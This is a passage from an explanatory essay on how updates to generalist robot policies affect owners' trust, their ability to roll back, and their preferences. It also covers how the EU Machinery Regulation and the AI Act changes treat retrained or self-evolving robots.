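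Bansal and colleagues also define a weaker condition, which fits robots better. An update is compatible with a particular user if it preserves the right answers in the cases where that user trusts the system. A household that never lets its robot handle knives loses nothing if the robot gets worse with knives. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) develops this idea by adapting the penalty to each user, and the benefit varied greatly between users. To do the same, a robot maker would have to train or at least select a version for each customer, which is harder with five billion weights than with a small classifier.

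Marvin gave advice and a person made the decision, so the experiment is most relevant where people use experience to decide when to trust a robot, watch it or step in, as a parent does when leaving the robot alone with the washing-up. At a packing site where the robot works behind a barrier and a remote team deals with every failure, it may not matter much which items the robot drops, as long as it drops fewer than before. The evidence therefore supports requiring a robot to be predictable in tasks where people have come to rely on it, but not in every task.

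### Updates the owner didn't ask for

An owner who corrects the cup task at least knows that something has changed. Sheidlower and colleagues' second concern is an update from the maker, which may arrive without the owner doing anything. The update may erase corrections that the owner taught the robot and make the owner's expectations of it inaccurate.

The owner's choice of version depends partly on where the policy runs. If the weights are on the robot, the owner can easily keep the previous version, since a policy the size of π0.7 takes up only about 10 gigabytes. If the robot sends its images to a server, it runs whatever version the maker provides, and the owner can go back only if the maker keeps the old one available. The fast updates that Physical Intelligence advertises probably help a start-up that is still trying to get its robot to work, but a factory that has trained its staff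 around one version may prefer an update on a fixed date, with a period in which it can be reversed.

Reverting to an earlier policy restores the old behaviour only if the rest of the system has stayed the same. A policy that worked with last year's cameras and joint controller may work badly with new ones, so an owner would want to restore all of the software together. Reverting also brings back the old policy's faults. Suppose the old policy dropped one cup in ten, and the new one drops one in fifty but folds towels badly. If a single policy handles both tasks, the owner has to choose between the two versions. With separate policies, the owner could keep the old towel policy and use the new cup policy.

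A notice to users can help when a maker can't avoid changing familiar behaviour. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a partly compatible update may be acceptable if it comes with an explanation of how the system has changed. For a robot policy, the explanation would have to come from tests, so it could cover only the tasks the maker tested. A useful notice would name the tasks that got worse as well as those that improved, and mention changes in speed or path even where the success rate stayed the same.

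Personal settings are another way to protect an owner's preferences. In Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues' *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (2024), users adjusted a trained robot's behaviour while it ran. The method gave them about as much control as sharing the steering with the robot would have, and the robot could still act on its own. Many people seem to want this kind of control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) cites earlier studies in which some participants preferred to operate a robot directly, even though they did the task worse that way.

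An update can change the effect of a user's saved settings. π0.7's prompt can include a speed, for example, but a later model trained on different recordings might move the robot faster at the same setting. A maker that promises to preserve personal settings would need to test how the robot moves after the update, as well as copy the saved values.

### Whether a retrained robot needs a new safety assessment

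On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on machines. The industrial technology company ABB explains that existing machines can stay in use under the old rules unless somebody makes a "substantial modification" to them after that date, in which case they count as new.

Retraining can qualify, since the definition covers changes made "by physical or digital means". But a change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

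- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety, by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The new risk requires either guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Most fine-tuning would probably not meet all of these conditions. If a laundry teaches its robot a new fold and the existing speed limits and barriers still protect the staff, the change isn't substantial, even if the robot now folds towels badly. If a factory retrains an arm to throw parts into a bin, which the maker never intended, and has to add a fence connected to the emergency stop, the change is probably substantial.

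Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new risk assessment and a declaration that the machine meets the rules. For most kinds of machine, a firm that makes such a modification can do the assessment itself. The test is stricter for an importer or distributor, which becomes the manufacturer if it changes a product in a way that "might" affect compliance. A private owner who modifies a robot for personal use is exempt from these duties.

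These definitions leave unclear whether a change to a generalist policy counts as foreseen if the maker foresaw the training but not its effects. A maker that sells a fine-tuning service has foreseen that customers will fine-tune, but it may not have foreseen that training on cups would make the robot swing its arm wider while folding towels. If foreseeing the training is enough, a maker could plan for "any further training", and very few changes would count as substantial. The maker's own planned updates also fall outside the definition, although the machine must have met the safety requirements when it went on sale.

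It is also unclear whether the Regulation covers every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under other EU rules on electrical safety or radio equipment. This exclusion plainly applies to a washing machine, but it was not written with humanoid robots that make beds in mind, and a court or the European Commission might have to decide whether it applies to them.

### Rules for machines that learn

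The Machinery Regulation has additional requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If such a system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer needs an assessment involving an independent testing body. A safety function protects people from a risk, for example by detecting a person and stopping the arm. A policy that folds towels doesn't normally perform one if a separate controller limits the arm's speed and force. If the manufacturer relies on the policy itself to avoid people, the policy may well be performing a safety function, and interference from a towel-folding update could then damage the robot's main means of protecting people.

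The Regulation's definitions don't cover "self-evolving". AGIBOT's robots, which received new weights every 50 training steps as they worked, seem to qualify. A policy whose weights change only when an engineer loads a new file may not, even though its behaviour can change just as much. The distinction matters because a self-evolving machine with some autonomy must not act beyond "its defined task and movement space". An engineer can define the movement space with a fence or joint limits, but defining the task is much harder when the policy accepts any instruction. A broad definition such as "housework" would permit almost anything, and a list of 44 approved jobs would remove much of the reason to buy a generalist robot.

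The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from intended changes in such a machine's behaviour. Nobody can list in advance how an update will affect every task, so a manufacturer can more easily show that a separate controller keeps the arm within safe limits than that the policy will never try to exceed them.

Some of the requirements resemble what users want. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must tell operators what it is going to do, and why, in a way they can understand. A written subtask such as "pick up the cup" might tell them what the robot will do. It's doubtful that a policy's written reasoning would tell them why, because that reasoning can be only loosely connected to the robot's movements. A machine must also be able to identify, in an easily accessible form, the software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of any change to its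 software. An owner could learn from this information that the software had been updated, but not what the robot now does differently.

The remaining records are meant for regulators. Manufacturers must make it possible to log each version of the safety software uploaded after sale and keep the log for five years, solely to prove compliance if an authority asks. Authorities can also request source code when they need it to check safety. The Regulation defines source code as written in a programming language that humans can understand. That definition covers the program that runs a policy but not the billions of weights that determine its movements.

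Harmonised standards may provide some of the detail. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, last revised in 2025. A manufacturer can't assume that following ISO 10218 satisfies the learning-related requirements unless the published reference includes them.

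The EU's AI Act would have added another set of duties, but in 2026 lawmakers agreed to weaken and delay some of its rules for industry. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reported the provisional deal in May. Parliament approved the changes in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

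*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that this package removed machinery and its AI safety components from the Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani, both trade union officials, object that workers have weaker protection in the meantime. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation's own data-recording rules may help in such a case if the braking system counts as self-evolving, although the records are intended for the authorities rather than the driver.

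These provisions regulate hazards, so they cover a drop in a robot's success rate only when it endangers someone. Manufacturers must pay particular attention to preventing objects held by a machine from falling, so an update that makes a robot drop heavy pans could be a safety problem as well as a nuisance. If an update makes it put shirts in the wrong drawer, that is for the owner and the manufacturer to resolve.

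### The comparison with phones and cars

People already accept updates that change their phones' menus and their cars' driver-assistance software, and most would rather adapt than keep the old bugs. A robot that is never updated keeps its faults too. In the user study in *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024), assistance that kept learning from its users improved over time and handled situations outside its training data, while a fixed version did not.

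The research on people supports this reply up to a point. Aronson and Short's participants adapted to unfamiliar assistance within minutes, and Bansal and colleagues' workers recovered once they had learned the new errors. But those people got immediate feedback and repeated the same task at least several times in a row, sometimes dozens of times. A household that uses its robot to clear the gutters twice a year would take much longer to learn about a new fault, and each failure it learned from could be expensive.

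A phone also shows a new menu before the user does anything, and a wrong tap can usually be undone, whereas a robot's new movement becomes visible only as the arm makes it, possibly while someone is reaching across the table. Cars are a closer comparison. Bansal and colleagues give over-the-air updates to Tesla's Autopilot as an example of the problem, because what a driver has learned about where to trust the system may be wrong after an update.

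Limits outside the network can remove much of this physical risk. If a separate controller keeps the arm slow near people and stops it on contact, no change to the weights can make the arm hit someone at full speed. This protection is worth having even if the policy never changes. It is less effective against harm from objects the robot handles, because a slow arm can still spill boiling water or leave a knife at the edge of a counter.

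A maker can reasonably have more freedom to update the policy when the limits outside it are stronger. An owner could accept automatic updates, and judge them by average performance, for a robot that sorts laundry alone in a closed room. If the robot cooks beside a child or lifts a patient, an update should wait until the owner agrees and someone has retested the familiar tasks with nobody within the robot's reach.
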